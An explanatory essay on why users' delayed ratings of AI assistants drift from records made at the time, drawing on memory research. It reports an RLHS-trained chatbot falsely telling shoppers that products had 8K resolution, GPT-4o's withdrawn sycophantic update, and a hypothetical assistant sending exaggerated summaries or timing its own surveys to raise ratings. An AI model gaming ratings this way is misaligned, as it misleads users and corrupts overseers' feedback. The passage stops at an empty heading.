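# Records made at the time as checks on delayed ratings of AI assistance

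## What delayed ratings of AI help measure, and three records that can check them

A delayed rating is a user's judgment of an AI assistant's help, given after the consequences of that help have had time to appear. Companies and researchers want such ratings because they bear on whether an assistant did people any good, not just whether people liked its answer when they read it. But users give these ratings from memory, and people partly rebuild their memories when they answer. Records made at the time can be used to check the ratings. Psychologists, medical researchers and survey methodologists have compared such records with later memories for decades. Research on users of AI assistants is recent and limited, so most conclusions about delayed ratings of AI still rely on findings about pain, moods and holidays.

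Suppose a student asks an assistant for a study plan eight weeks before a statistics exam. The assistant writes the plan, answers her questions along the way and rearranges the timetable when she falls behind. Two weeks after the exam, when she knows her mark, the company behind the assistant asks her to rate how much the assistant helped, from 1 to 5. She answers 5, though in week four she would have said 3.

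### Why anyone waits

In week one the student can judge whether the plan looks sensible. She cannot know whether it covers what the examiners will ask, or whether she will keep to it. An immediate rating is therefore partly a forecast, and the assistant supplied much of the material she forecasts from. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, showed in simulation where this can lead. A chatbot advised simulated shoppers on products whose features only the chatbot could see, and the researchers trained it on ratings given at the end of each conversation. Satisfaction rose as training went on, while the value the shoppers got from their purchases fell. In one example the trained chatbot claimed that two products had the 8K resolution a customer wanted, when neither did. (Training on hindsight feedback, where the evaluator sees consequences before rating, is the remedy they propose.)

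Something similar happened in ChatGPT in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users. OpenAI tests candidate models on small groups of users and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and said it would change its feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". In August, in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it promised better measures of long-term usefulness.

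Thumbs-up clicks can also favour conversations that users may later regret. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's assistant, for their potential to disempower the user. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential at rates above the baseline. This could reflect a weakness of short-term preferences or a real liking for deferring, and we cannot tell which from the clicks alone.

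So there is a good case for waiting, but the student now has to recall eight weeks and weigh them against each other, which she did not have to do in week four. Kahneman and Riis, in *Living, and thinking about it*, describe these two steps as accurate retrieval of past feelings and a reasonable integration of experiences spread over time. Both are prone to error.

### Reconstruction

Reconstruction means rebuilding a past experience from fragments, present beliefs and later information. Survey researchers most often use the account that the psychologists Robinson and Clore (2002) give in *Belief and feeling*. They distinguish emotion, which belongs to a particular time and place, from beliefs about emotion, which do not. People base their reports on the most specific knowledge they can still access. *Feeling and Thinking about It Are Two Different Things*, a paper on capturing emotions during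 extreme sports, lists the four kinds of knowledge in order.

While the student struggles with a problem set in week three, she can report her frustration by noticing it. This experiential knowledge can't be stored. A day later she has episodic memories of the desk, the question she got stuck on, and the explanation that finally worked, and she can use them to reconstruct the feeling fairly well. When she can't recall the episodes, she relies on a belief about the situation (study plans help people who stick to them), and after that on a belief about herself (she works well with structure). Robinson and Clore wrote about emotions. Applying their account to judgments of usefulness is a modest extension, since survey researchers already apply it to pain and other symptoms.

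The evidence is mixed on how memories lose detail. Lifanov, Linde-Domingo and Wimber (2021), in *Feature-specific reaction times reveal a semanticisation of memories over time*, had people learn pairs of verbs and pictures, then recall the pictures immediately and again two days later. People recalled a picture's meaning faster than its visual detail, and the gap widened over the two days. *The effects of delay on objective memory* describes an experiment in which people recalled fewer words after about fifteen minutes, but remembered the background behind each word they still recalled as well as before. This suggests that people forget some episodes entirely and keep the detail of the rest. Either way, the student remembers less after ten weeks, though both experiments tested much shorter delays.

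If people switched from recalling episodes to relying on general beliefs after a known period, a company could ask for ratings just before then, but the evidence for such a switch is mixed. Robinson and Barrett (2009), in *Belief and Feeling in Self-reports of Emotion*, summarise timing evidence that seemed to place it at about "the last few weeks". Up to that point, people took longer to rate their emotions over longer periods, as they would if they were collecting episodes and adding them up. Beyond it, they became somewhat faster, as they would if they were consulting a general belief. Walentynowicz, Schneider and Stone (2018), in *The effects of time frames on self-report*, looked for the switch with 469 adults, eight feelings and symptoms, and periods from "right now" to the last year, and found no consistent sign of one. For six of the eight states, response times kept rising steadily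 as the periods got longer. People may keep trying to retrieve episodes even for long periods. They probably use both kinds of knowledge, in proportions that nobody can work out from the length of the period, so a company cannot assume that a rating after two weeks is safe and one after two months is not.

The direction of the error depends on what people believe about change. According to Schwarz (2007), *Retrospective and Concurrent Self-Reports*, people who expect stability use the present as a benchmark and adjust too little, so chronic-pain patients who hurt today overestimate last week's pain. People who expect improvement remember the past as worse than it was. After a study-skills course that produced no measurable improvement, students recalled their earlier skills as poorer than they had rated them before the course. Our student has good reason to expect a study plan to help, and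 could make the same mistake.

"Did it help?" is even harder to answer because it is about cause. The student could answer it from observation only by comparing her mark with the one she would have got without the plan, which she never saw. Schwarz (2011), in *Why Researchers Should Think "Real-Time"*, argues that people asked about causes rely on lay theories, and that their answers are useful only to the extent that those theories are right.

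He also warns against treating agreement between a prediction and a later memory as confirmation that the memory is accurate. People use the same general beliefs to predict how an experience will feel and to remember it afterwards, so the two tend to agree even where reports made during the experience do not. If the student expected the plan to be a great help and later remembers it as one, the match is little evidence that it was. But researchers who followed college students through a spring-break holiday found that remembered enjoyment predicted the wish to repeat the trip better than enjoyment reported during it. Similarly, the student's 5 may predict fairly well whether she will use the assistant for her next exam, even if it describes the eight weeks poorly.

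### Why a later rating differs from an earlier one

The student's rating rose from 3 to 5, possibly because the exam gave her new information. It covered regression, and in week four she had thought the plan's two weeks on regression were excessive. If that is why her rating rose, the later rating corrects the earlier one and is the better measure of whether the assistant helped.

Ordinary memory error would also produce a 5, without anyone intending it. She did well, so she might remember the weeks as more productive than they felt, or she might fill gaps in her memory with her belief that study plans work.

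Or the assistant may have influenced her rating. Suppose it ended each week by telling her how little she had known at the start, and sent a warm summary of her progress the day before the rating request. Accurate messages might count as information, but exaggerated ones raise the rating without improving the help, and rewarding an assistant on delayed ratings encourages it to send them.

Direct evidence on influence of this kind is scarce. The closest experiment, *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), concerns witness interviews. Misleading questions in a survey produced false memories in 21.6% of responses, a chatbot with a fixed script in 26.8%, and a chatbot that generated its own replies in 36.4%, which was 36.8% a week later. But the experimenters had built the chatbot to mislead, and the memories were of a crime rather than of help received.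 A chatbot can evidently plant errors that last a week, but whether training on delayed ratings would teach an assistant to do so is an open question.

The recall gap is the difference between a delayed rating and the record made at the time, on the same scale. Here it is two points, but some of that may be legitimate, because only memory error and influence are distortions. The wording of the question can help separate the legitimate part from the distortion. If the company asks "How useful did the plan seem to you in week four?", nothing that happened after week four should change the answer, and any departure from 3 is distortion or noise. If it asks "How much did the plan help?", the exam result should count.

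A distortion also does less harm when it affects every assistant equally. If memory adds half a point to every assistant's rating, their ranking does not change. Influence is unlikely to be so even, because one assistant may send a flattering summary and another may not. A differential distortion is a recall gap that differs between two assistants, so it does not cancel out when one compares them.

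### Records made at the time

The most direct check is to ask the student earlier. In experience sampling, also called ecological momentary assessment, a phone signals people at random moments, at fixed times or after a set event, and they answer a few short questions about what they are doing or feeling. The student might get a signal three times a day and rate how useful her current study session is. Day reconstruction interrupts her less. The next day, she divides the whole day, from getting up to going to bed, into episodes and then rates each one. Reconstructing a full day takes 45 to 75 minutes, according to Schwarz.

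A verbatim log is a complete, time-stamped record of what the user and the assistant wrote and did. The student's would contain the original plan, every revision, and her complaint in week three that the exercises were too easy. In a dataset described in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026), one person searched for "Conference poster layout", looked at the AI-written overview for 42.6 seconds and then searched for "Two-column poster, color scheme". The second search could mean that the overview had failed, or that the user had taken its advice and moved on, and an analyst would have had to guess without the user's feedback, which was recorded alongside the searches. The user said that the overview was too wordy, but not that it was the wrong thing. Work records such as timings are also useful, and they can contradict what users believe. In a trial by the evaluation organisation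 METR, developers believed AI tools had sped them up, but the timings showed that the tools had slowed them down.

A registered prediction is a claim with a probability, a deadline and a test, stored before the outcome is known in a form that can't be changed. In week one, the assistant might predict a 70% chance that the student scores at least 65 if she completes six of the eight weeks. Her exam score then shows whether she reached 65, without relying on her memory. One exam result provides very little evidence about whether 70% was the right number, so predictions are informative only when there are many of them.

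### Four tests of a record

None of these records is simply the truth against which to mark the delayed rating. Four questions apply to each of them.

1. Was it fixed in time? The student's 3 has to carry a date from week four. If she supplies it after the exam, it is a second delayed rating. Schwarz cites back-pain patients who, once their treatment was over, recalled more initial pain than they had recorded before it began, which made the treatment look more successful than it was. For a prediction the requirement is stricter, since someone must store it before anybody knows the result.

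2. Could the assistant alter it? An assistant that can edit the log, or that writes the summary which later stands in for the log, can change the record directly. It can also work on the person. If the assistant itself chooses when to ask the student for a momentary report, it can ask just after praising her, and a correct time stamp will not reveal the problem.

3. Does it cover what matters? Momentary reports capture how useful a session feels, which is not the same as how much she learns. Random signals also miss rare events. Stone, Schneider and Smyth (2022), in *Evaluation of Pressing Issues in Ecological Momentary Assessment*, give the example of an argument with a spouse, which five signals a day for a week will probably not catch; one wrong formula from the assistant in week two could slip through in the same way. The log omits her hours with the textbook. The exam prediction covers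 the mark, but not what she would have scored without the plan.

4. Can it be compared with the delayed rating? Using the same 1-to-5 scale is not enough. People asked how often they were angry over the past year think of serious episodes, and people asked about the past week think of minor ones, so a change of period can change the question. Nor do people always answer about the moment when asked to. Stone and colleagues report that 68% of participants with minimal training said they had used the right time frame, against 98% with fuller training. They also describe a laboratory study in which some groups received more painful pressure than others, yet average pain ratings did not differ, because people had rated each stimulus against the range they had felt. Nobody yet knows how far this holds in daily life. If it does, students with a consistently better assistant could give the same average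 momentary ratings as students with a worse one.

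## Experiments that compare a memory with an earlier answer

A simple way to measure memory error is to ask people a question, record their answer, and later ask them what they said. Because the second question is about their original answer, a consistent difference in one direction is a distortion. Psychologists have used this design since the 1970s. Similar experiments use minute-by-minute ratings or a computer's record of who wrote what instead of the earlier answer.

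### The starting point

The study-skills course described earlier was part of an experiment by Conway and Ross (1984), *Getting What You Want by Revising What You Had*. The researchers randomly assigned applicants to the course or to a waiting list. Everyone rated their study skills at the start and, when the course ended three weeks later, tried to recall those ratings as exactly as they could. Students who had taken the course remembered their first ratings as lower than they had been. Students on the waiting list also made mistakes, but in no consistent direction.

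Both groups had waited equally long, so ordinary forgetting cannot explain the difference. Only the students on the course had a reason to expect an improvement.

Conway and Ross also looked at grades. The course did not raise them, but the students who took it expected better grades and, some months later, remembered their grades for that term as higher than they were. This result is firmer than the one about study skills, because remembered grades can be checked against the university's records, while a student's first rating of their own study skills is only an opinion.

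An error of this kind would lead the student with the study plan to report progress she hadn't made. Suppose she rates herself 3 out of 5 in statistics in week one and would give the same rating after the exam. If she remembers week one as a 2, she will report a gain of one point and may well credit the assistant with it. A company that had kept her first answer would see no gain.

Beliefs about a partner can distort memory in a similar way. Holmberg and Holmes, in a chapter of Schwarz and Sudman's *Autobiographical Memory and the Validity of Retrospective Reports* (1994), compared married people's feelings toward their spouse on the days of a pleasant and an unpleasant event with what they later recalled feeling. The original feelings were the best predictor of the recalled ones, but the errors varied with how much people trusted their spouse. On a 7-point scale, people with high trust had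 reported 4.83 on the unpleasant day and recalled 4.76, while people with medium trust had reported 4.50 and recalled 3.94. Trust accounted for about 30% of the variance in the distortions for the pleasant event and about 12% for the unpleasant one. Once the researchers had taken trust into account, how people felt about their spouse on the day they were remembering did not reliably explain any more of the distortion.

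The medium-trust couples were fairly satisfied with their marriages, averaging 6.1 out of 7. Nobody can assign trust at random, so something else that goes with trust may explain the result. Trust in software may also work differently from trust in a husband. If it works the same way, users will remember a trusted assistant's bad days more kindly than those of an equally good assistant they trust less, which would be a differential distortion.

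### The summary of an episode

People who remember single moments correctly can still make mistakes when they combine them into an overall judgment. *Patients' Memories of Painful Medical Treatments* (Redelmeier and Kahneman, 1996) reports on 154 patients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera, and 133 having lithotripsy, which breaks up kidney stones with shock waves. The patients rated their pain from 0 to 10 every minute during the procedure, and afterwards judged the total amount of pain.

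The worst pain recorded at any point and the pain recorded in the last three minutes predicted these judgments well. This is the peak-end pattern. The length of the procedure made hardly any difference, although some colonoscopies lasted a few minutes and others more than an hour. Psychologists call this duration neglect.

An invented example shows how odd the results can be. One patient has an eight-minute procedure and gives the ratings 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 8 and 7. A second patient gives the same eight ratings, and then the procedure continues for four more minutes, at 5, 4, 3 and 2. Adding up the minutes gives 47 for the first patient and 61 for the second. A common way to approximate the remembered pain is to average the peak and the final rating:

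remembered pain ≈ (peak + end) / 2

That gives 7.5 for the first patient and 5 for the second. The second patient went through everything the first did, plus four more minutes of pain, but should remember the procedure as milder.

The 1996 study did not assign patients to different endings, so those whose procedures ended gently might have differed from the others in other ways. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) addressed this in *Memories of Colonoscopy*, a randomised trial with 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in place for a short time at the end, which was uncomfortable but hurt less than the earlier part of the procedure. These patients rated the final moments at 1.7 out of 10, against 2.5 in the other group, and the whole experience as less unpleasant, at 4.4 against 4.9. They were also somewhat more likely to return for another colonoscopy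 in the following years.

Half a point is a modest effect, but the doctors produced it by making the procedure longer. An earlier laboratory experiment had found the same effect with cold water. In one trial, people held a hand in 57°F water for 60 seconds. In another, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 59°F. They remembered the longer trial as less unpleasant, and most chose it when they had to repeat one of the two.

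If the student gives extra weight to the end when making a delayed rating, a warm summary just before the rating request will raise that rating out of proportion to the time the summary takes to read. It would barely change the average of ratings collected throughout the eight weeks, because the final session is a small part of that average.

But these experiments dealt with unpleasant sensations that lasted minutes and that people judged as a single episode. Eight weeks of study have many beginnings and endings, and the student may not think of the last message before the rating request as an ending. Unlike with pain, a late part of the help can also properly count for more. If the plan's final week covered exactly what came up in the exam, she is right to give it more weight than week two. The patients were asked about total pain, and a longer procedure at the same intensity contains more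 of it, so the minute-by-minute record gives strong grounds for criticizing their summaries. There is no comparable rule for adding up eight weeks of help.

### The forecast

In *"I Knew It Would Happen"*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1975) describe an experiment about Richard Nixon's 1972 trips to Peking and Moscow. Before the trips, they asked Israeli students how likely various outcomes were, for example that Nixon would meet Mao at least once. Afterwards they asked the students, without having warned them, to remember the percentages they had given. They also asked which of the events the students believed had happened. The delay ranged from about two weeks to six months.

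About three quarters of the students remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they thought had happened. They also tended to remember giving lower probabilities than they had to events they thought had not happened, but this tendency was weaker. About two in three students showed the shift after two weeks, and more than four in five did after several months. These figures count students regardless of the size of the shift, so a student who remembers 62% instead of 60% counts the same as one who remembers 90%.

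Fischhoff and Beyth's experiment is the best-known demonstration of hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, distinguish three forms of the bias: people may misremember what they predicted, come to think the event was objectively likely, or think better of their own ability to predict. Fischhoff and Beyth measured the first. Any of the three can affect a rating of an AI assistant.

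Two meta-analyses estimate the typical size of the effect. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) pooled more than a hundred studies and found an average correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and the judgment, which they considered small. The effect was larger for events that had happened than for events that had not. Guilbault and colleagues (2004) combined 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations. A correlation of 0.17 corresponds to roughly a third of a standard deviation, so the two estimates are close. With a difference of 0.39, the typical person who knows the outcome gives a higher probability than about 65% of those who don't.

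Both averages mix memory experiments with another design, in which people learn the outcome first and then say what they would have predicted without knowing it, so they show only roughly how far remembered forecasts move. Bernstein et al. (2016), in *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias*, report hindsight bias in children, adults and elderly people, with preschoolers and the elderly more prone to it. Experimenters have found it with general-knowledge questions, real events, and judgments about things people saw, heard or tasted.

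Hindsight bias could lower an assistant's rating as well as raise it. In week four the student thought that two weeks on regression were excessive. After an exam full of regression questions, she may remember having expected them all along. The plan would then seem to contain only what she already knew, and she would give the assistant less credit than it deserves. Conway and Ross's students made the opposite error. They remembered knowing less than they had claimed at the time, so they had more improvement to attribute to the course. Which error is stronger will depend on whether the user is thinking about her skills or her expectations, and perhaps on which of the two the assistant has reminded her of.

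The remedy is to write the forecast down. Partly for the same reason, medical researchers enter a trial's main outcome in a public registry before they have results. Asking somebody else to judge does not avoid the problem, because knowing the outcome sways outside raters too.

### The author

To say how much an assistant helped, people have to remember what it did. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) tested how well they remember. In the study, 184 adults in Britain and the United States, most of them frequent users of AI tools, thought of solutions to eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans or how students should divide the work on a group essay. Each person produced five ideas per problem, each a few keywords long, and then wrote one sentence about every idea. A chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini was available for half of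 the ideas and half of the sentences, which gave four combinations: idea and sentence both without AI, both with AI, an AI idea with the person's own sentence, and the person's own idea with an AI sentence.

About six days later, the participants saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 new ones. Fewer than one in ten had guessed that the study was about memory. For each sentence, they said whether they remembered working on it. If they did, they also said whether they had come up with the idea and the wording on their own or with AI, and how sure they were. The experimenters knew the right answers because their software had controlled when the chatbot was available.

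| Idea | Sentence | Idea's source correct | Sentence's source correct | Confidence about the idea (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 92.4% | 91.5% | 85.2 |
| With AI | With AI | 79.3% | 89.2% | 78.9 |
| Own | With AI | 64.0% | 80.0% | 80.3 |
| With AI | Own | 37.7% | 79.0% | 80.0 |

The accuracy figures are estimates from a statistical model fitted to all the answers. Guessing would have produced 50%. The bottom row covers ideas that people had taken from the chatbot and written up themselves, which they usually remembered as their own.

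Zindulka and colleagues suggest that working on an idea makes it feel self-generated, but there may also be a simpler explanation. The memory test showed the sentence but not the original keywords, and 58% of participants said that writing style had helped them decide. Someone who recognises her own sentence may assume that the idea behind it was also hers. She would be right only when the idea and the sentence came from the same source, which fits the pattern in the table. Ordinary users could make the same mistake, since they keep the finished essay and look at that.

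A second model, which separates remembering from guessing, supports this reading. According to its estimates, people who recognised an item remembered the source of the idea 39% of the time and the source of the sentence 62% of the time. When they had to guess, they tended to credit themselves with the idea and the AI with the sentence. The model reproduced the average answers well, but not how answers to individual items varied together, so these percentages describe the typical item and will be inaccurate for many individual items.

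Confidence was little help in finding the errors. Between the top and bottom rows, accuracy about the idea's source fell by 55 percentage points, while confidence fell by only five points out of 100. In the two mixed workflows, people were about equally confident about the idea's source when they were right and when they were wrong. At the end, participants estimated how many sources they had identified correctly. Their estimates were on average 1.12 times their actual score for ideas and 1.06 times for sentences. They were therefore mildly overconfident across the whole test, but they misjudged their accuracy much more in the mixed cases.

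People also trust their own memory when somebody contradicts it. Ross and Buehler, in another chapter of the collection edited by Schwarz and Sudman, describe a thesis by James Karr. He asked undergraduates to write down both versions of an event that they and another person remembered differently. The students rated the disputed statements in their own version as fairly accurate and those in the other person's as inaccurate. Outside readers saw no difference between the two versions. So a company can't fix delayed ratings by keeping only those from users who say they are certain.

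Zindulka and colleagues' results suggest that delayed ratings of a chatbot's help could be too low or too high, though they did not ask participants how helpful it had been. A student who gets her essay's ideas from an assistant and writes the text herself will often forget where the ideas came from, and so probably underrate the help. If she brings her own ideas and has the assistant write the text, she will sometimes credit it with ideas that were hers. Two assistants that help equally, one mostly with ideas and the other mostly with drafting, could then receive different delayed ratings solely because of these memory errors.

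### Whether the earlier answer was the better one

A memory that differs from an earlier answer is wrong about that answer, but the difference doesn't show that the earlier answer was accurate. Ross and Buehler call the usual assumption, that recollections are accurate to the extent that they agree with the first account, "plausible, although not necessarily valid". They are tempted to trust a diary about what someone ate for dinner more than a diary about a marital dispute, though they knew of no data that directly supported even this. Judging how useful a study session was takes a good deal of interpretation, so it is more like describing the dispute than recording the dinner.

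In one evaluation of a training course, people's first answers appeared to be the less accurate ones. In 1979 Howard and colleagues described a US Air Force workshop on communication skills that was meant to make people less dogmatic. According to questionnaires filled in before and after, it had made them more dogmatic. The participants said the workshop had taught them what dogmatism was, and that they had rated themselves too favourably at the start. Evaluators use the term "response shift" for this kind of change in how a person understands a scale whose wording stays the same.

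They usually deal with this by asking people, once a programme is over, to recall what they knew or did before it. *Retrospective Pretest*, an article on evaluating professional development, describes this method. Campbell and Stanley recommended it in 1963 for cases where testing people beforehand is difficult or impossible. It would be cheap for an AI company because it needs no contact with users until the end, but it relies on the kind of memory that Conway and Ross found to be biased.

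The two findings are hard to tell apart from the ratings alone, because both groups lowered their ratings of where they began. The Air Force trainees may have done so because they had learned something, while the study-skills students did so after a course that had not improved their grades. To help tell the two explanations apart, the company could ask the student what she answered in week one, and then what she would answer for week one knowing what she knows now. If she correctly remembers saying 3 but now thinks 2 was more accurate, her standard has changed, and she may be right. If she believes she said 2, she has misremembered. A short statistics test in week one would be even better, because it doesn't depend on her opinion at either time.

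A company can't use the effect sizes from these experiments to correct its ratings, because they come from different scales, delays and subjects, and no participant recalled an earlier rating of an AI assistant's help. Giving a first answer may also affect the result, since someone who rated her skills in week one can sometimes remember the number she chose. Most users of an assistant never chose a number and have only their impressions to go on, so their errors could be larger. Other conditions could make their errors smaller. Zindulka and colleagues had people produce 40 short ideas in one sitting, on problems that were not their own, and did not let them look at the chat again. The student worked for eight weeks on one exam that mattered to her, and she can usually scroll back through the conversation before she answers.

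## Experience sampling in daily life and with AI assistants

Most of the memory experiments compared one earlier answer with a later one. Experience sampling collects dozens of answers from each person during an ordinary week. If researchers then ask the person to look back on that week, they can measure the recall gap under conditions much closer to those of an AI user, who has worked, seen other people and slept badly between getting the help and rating it.

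### The procedure

Participants first install an app and practise the questions. In *For Whom, and for What, Is Experience Sampling More Accurate*, Ellison, Trahan and colleagues (2020) asked students to move a slider from 0 to 100 for two statements, "Right now, I feel stressed" and "Right now, I feel good about myself". Each time the app signals them, participants have a limited time to answer, and the app stores the answer with the time. In *Recalling Experiences*, Zygar-Hoffmann and Schönbrodt asked couples about their relationship and usually gave them 45 minutes before a survey expired. After the last signal, the researchers average each person's answers. Some days later, they ask each person to rate the whole period on the same scale.

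Participants cannot prepare for random signals, and their answers cover their activities roughly in proportion to the time each takes. The couples got five such signals a day, spread over their waking hours. Fixed intervals show how one state leads into the next, but participants know when the next question is due and can arrange their day around it. The students in Ellison and colleagues' study answered every 15 minutes for eight hours on each of two days, for a total of 64 signals. An event schedule suits brief or rare events, such as smoking a cigarette, having a quarrel or chatting with an assistant.

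### Catching a ten-minute session

Random signals work well for moods, because people are always in some mood. They work badly for an activity that takes up little of the day. Suppose the student with the study plan is awake for 14 hours, or 840 minutes, gets six random signals and spends ten minutes with her assistant. The chance that at least one signal falls within the session is

1 − (1 − 10/840)⁶ ≈ 0.07

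If she has one such session a day for eight weeks, the company will send her 336 signals and catch about four of her 56 sessions. The company would need to send 58 signals a day to have an even chance of catching any given session. The 15-minute schedule would catch two sessions in three, but the students in Ellison and colleagues' study followed it for only two days.

The company could instead ask at every signal whether she has used the assistant since the previous signal, and how useful it was. The company would then miss only the sessions she forgets to mention. But the signals average more than two hours apart, so she would again be answering from memory, although the sessions would be more recent.

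The other solution is to ask the student when a session ends. This can cover every session, but it lets the assistant affect when the question appears. An assistant trained on those ratings could learn to prolong a failing session until something works. A student who closes the app in annoyance may also never see the question. Separate software could reduce these problems by choosing one session in five at random and asking about it 20 minutes after her last message. The software would not tell the assistant which sessions it had chosen, and a list of them would show how many questions she had left unanswered.

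Even then, the questions stop if she stops using the assistant, whereas random signals would keep reaching her. If she gives up on it in week five, the average covers only the weeks when she still thought it worth opening.

### How far recollections differ from the reports

In *Biases in retrospective self-report of emotions and pain* (Walentynowicz, 2019), patients with chronic pain rated their pain and their positive and negative moods several times a day for two one-week periods, and recalled each week when it ended. They recalled all three as more intense than the average of their ratings at the time. For pain and negative mood, the size of this gap depended on how much a patient's ratings had varied, how high they had peaked and how the patient felt when recalling the week.

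The gap was moderately stable between the two periods, but a patient who overstated pain did not necessarily overstate moods. So a company that knew how much a user overstates her stress could not use that figure to correct her rating of an assistant.

In their larger study, Zygar-Hoffmann and Schönbrodt followed 510 people for four weeks and asked them to look back an average of about two days after the end. Participants recalled being more annoyed with their partners than they had reported at the time, by 0.87 points on a 0-to-10 scale. Their recalled ratings did not reliably differ from the original ones on two positive questions, about how they felt about the relationship and how satisfied they were in it. Ellison and colleagues waited about a week and found that students overstated their stress in both studies. The students recalled their self-esteem almost exactly in one study and slightly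 too low in the other.

In *Are Retrospective Assessments Means of People's Experiences?*, Leertouwer, Schuurman and Vermunt (2022) reanalysed data from students who rated their positive and negative emotions three times a day for two weeks. The last column of the table gives each gap as a percentage of the scale's range.

| Feeling | Study and scale | Average at the time | Recalled average | Gap |
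|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | Ellison and colleagues, first study, 0–100 | 34.2 | 41.4 | +7% |
| Stress | Ellison and colleagues, second study, 0–100 | 37.8 | 47.0 | +9% |
| Annoyance with partner | Zygar-Hoffmann and Schönbrodt, 0–10 | 0.85 | 1.72 | +9% |
| Negative emotions | Leertouwer and colleagues, 1–5 | 1.51 | 1.93 | +10% |
| Self-esteem | Ellison and colleagues, first study, 0–100 | 65.4 | 66.1 | +1% |
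| Self-esteem | Ellison and colleagues, second study, 0–100 | 66.4 | 64.3 | −2% |
| Feeling about the relationship | Zygar-Hoffmann and Schönbrodt, 0–10 | 7.25 | 7.23 | 0% |
| Positive emotions | Leertouwer and colleagues, 1–5 | 2.70 | 2.76 | +1% |

The four negative feelings show gaps of 7 to 10% of the scale, and the positive ones show almost none. Part of this difference may arise because people who report almost no annoyance can hardly remember less of it, so even random errors push the recalled average up. But that cannot explain the stress results, because stress averaged well above zero. The figures for emotions are the least certain, because the recall questionnaire covered twenty specific emotions, while the phone ratings covered positive and negative emotions in general.

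If judgments of help follow the same pattern as these feelings, the average gap between delayed ratings and ratings made at the time should be smaller for "How useful was it?" than for "How frustrating was it?". This is a guess, because none of these studies asked about usefulness and the pain patients overstated even their positive moods.

Individual gaps can also be large when the average gap is small. In the data that Leertouwer and colleagues reanalysed, the average gap for positive emotions was 0.06 points on a scale from 1 to 5, but the standard deviation was 0.84. Averaging over many users removes these errors if they are unrelated to the assistant, but a company that wants to know whether the assistant helped one particular student can't remove them this way.

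Some of the errors would probably be related to the assistant. Among the couples, people who were more satisfied with the relationship when they looked back remembered the four weeks more favorably than others with the same average momentary ratings. One standard deviation more satisfaction went with a recollection about 0.6 points higher, out of 10. Satisfaction measured before the four weeks mattered less. An assistant that wins the student's goodwill shortly before the rating request could therefore lead her to remember week three more favorably. However, the couples' data are correlational, and people may have been more satisfied at the end because of good moments that the signals missed.

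The couples' recall also exaggerated the differences between them. For each extra point of average annoyance reported at the time, they recalled about 1.4 extra points. If users do the same, the recall gap will be larger for an irritating assistant than for a pleasant one. This is a differential distortion, but in this case it would not change which assistant users recall as more annoying.

The peak-end pattern from the medical experiments hardly appeared over these longer periods. The plain average of a person's reports best predicted their recollection, and adding the worst moments or the last day improved the prediction only slightly. This is somewhat reassuring about delayed ratings because it suggests that one warm final message would not dominate the student's memory of eight weeks.

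Ellison and colleagues also tested whether people remember how their feelings changed together. They showed each student in the first study four diagrams of how stress and self-esteem had affected each other from one 15-minute period to the next, one of them fitted to the student's own answers. Of 60 students, 14 picked their own diagram, about as many as would be expected from guessing. In the second study, students drew the connections themselves. They tended to show more influence between feelings than the data supported and to leave out the simplest connection, that people who are stressed now will probably still be stressed in 15 minutes.

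The question "Did the assistant help?" is about such connections, so this result is more worrying for delayed ratings than stress being overstated by a few points. But 64 answers are few for estimating a diagram, and some students may have correctly remembered connections that the statistical analysis did not detect.

### Which answer should count

The spring-break study described earlier, *What to Do on Spring Break?* (Wirtz et al., 2003), gives one reason to doubt that momentary reports are the better measure. Students expected and remembered both more pleasant and more unpleasant feelings than they reported during the holiday, but only their memories directly predicted their wish to take a similar trip.

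Wirtz and colleagues thought that reports made at the time were probably closer to the experience, but that memories were better for predicting choices. That makes sense, because people deciding whether to repeat a holiday have only their memory of it to go on, accurate or not. However, the study measured whether people said they wanted to repeat the holiday, not whether they booked it.

The result can be different when the reports are used to predict an actual outcome. Zygar-Hoffmann and Schönbrodt cite a study by Oishi and Sullivan (2006) in which couples' daily reports were better than their recollections at predicting whether they would stay together. However, the daily reports did not improve the prediction when added to a single general rating of the relationship.

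For an AI company, the choice depends on whether it wants to predict renewals or to know how well the eight weeks went. The student's wish to renew is weak evidence of how well they went, because an assistant would also get more renewals if it led her to remember its help more favorably without helping her more.

Leertouwer and colleagues question the practice of comparing delayed ratings with the average of momentary reports. Researchers usually ask something like "How excited did you feel last week?", which leaves people free to decide how to sum up the week instead of asking them for an average. Someone who answers by thinking of the most exciting day can therefore give a rating that differs from the average without misremembering anything.

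Leertouwer and colleagues examined each participant separately to see how many might have given an average anyway. They adjusted the proportions of 1s, 2s, 3s, 4s and 5s in the participant's momentary answers as little as possible until their average equalled the recalled score. Then they tested whether the adjusted proportions differed from the real ones by more than chance would allow. If not, the recalled score could have been the average of the momentary answers. This was true of 46 of 91 participants for positive emotions and 56 for negative emotions.

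They also point out that the phone reports may be incomplete. One participant never reported more than 2 out of 5 for negative emotions but recalled 3.3. This person had answered only 64% of the questions, so a bad afternoon may have gone unrecorded, and the recollection could be more accurate than the phone reports. About half of the participants with the most extreme gaps between reported and recalled emotions had answered few questions.

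A participant can pass this test without having remembered correctly, because each gave between 17 and 42 answers, which is few for detecting a modest difference. Leertouwer and colleagues nevertheless thought the test was strict. The average gap for negative emotions also remains, regardless of how individual participants did on the test.

Missing answers cannot explain every gap either. Ellison and colleagues asked students specifically for their average stress level, and those in the first study had answered 94% of the signals. Missing answers could account for the extra stress they recalled only if their stress at the unanswered signals had averaged about 150, on a scale that ends at 100. In that study at least, most of the gap must have had another source, most likely memory.

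Momentary reports are more trustworthy as a check on a later rating when people answered nearly all of the questions and were later asked for an average. A company can ask the student how useful her sessions were on average, and compare her answer with her momentary reports only if she answered most of the signals.

### Missing and careless answers

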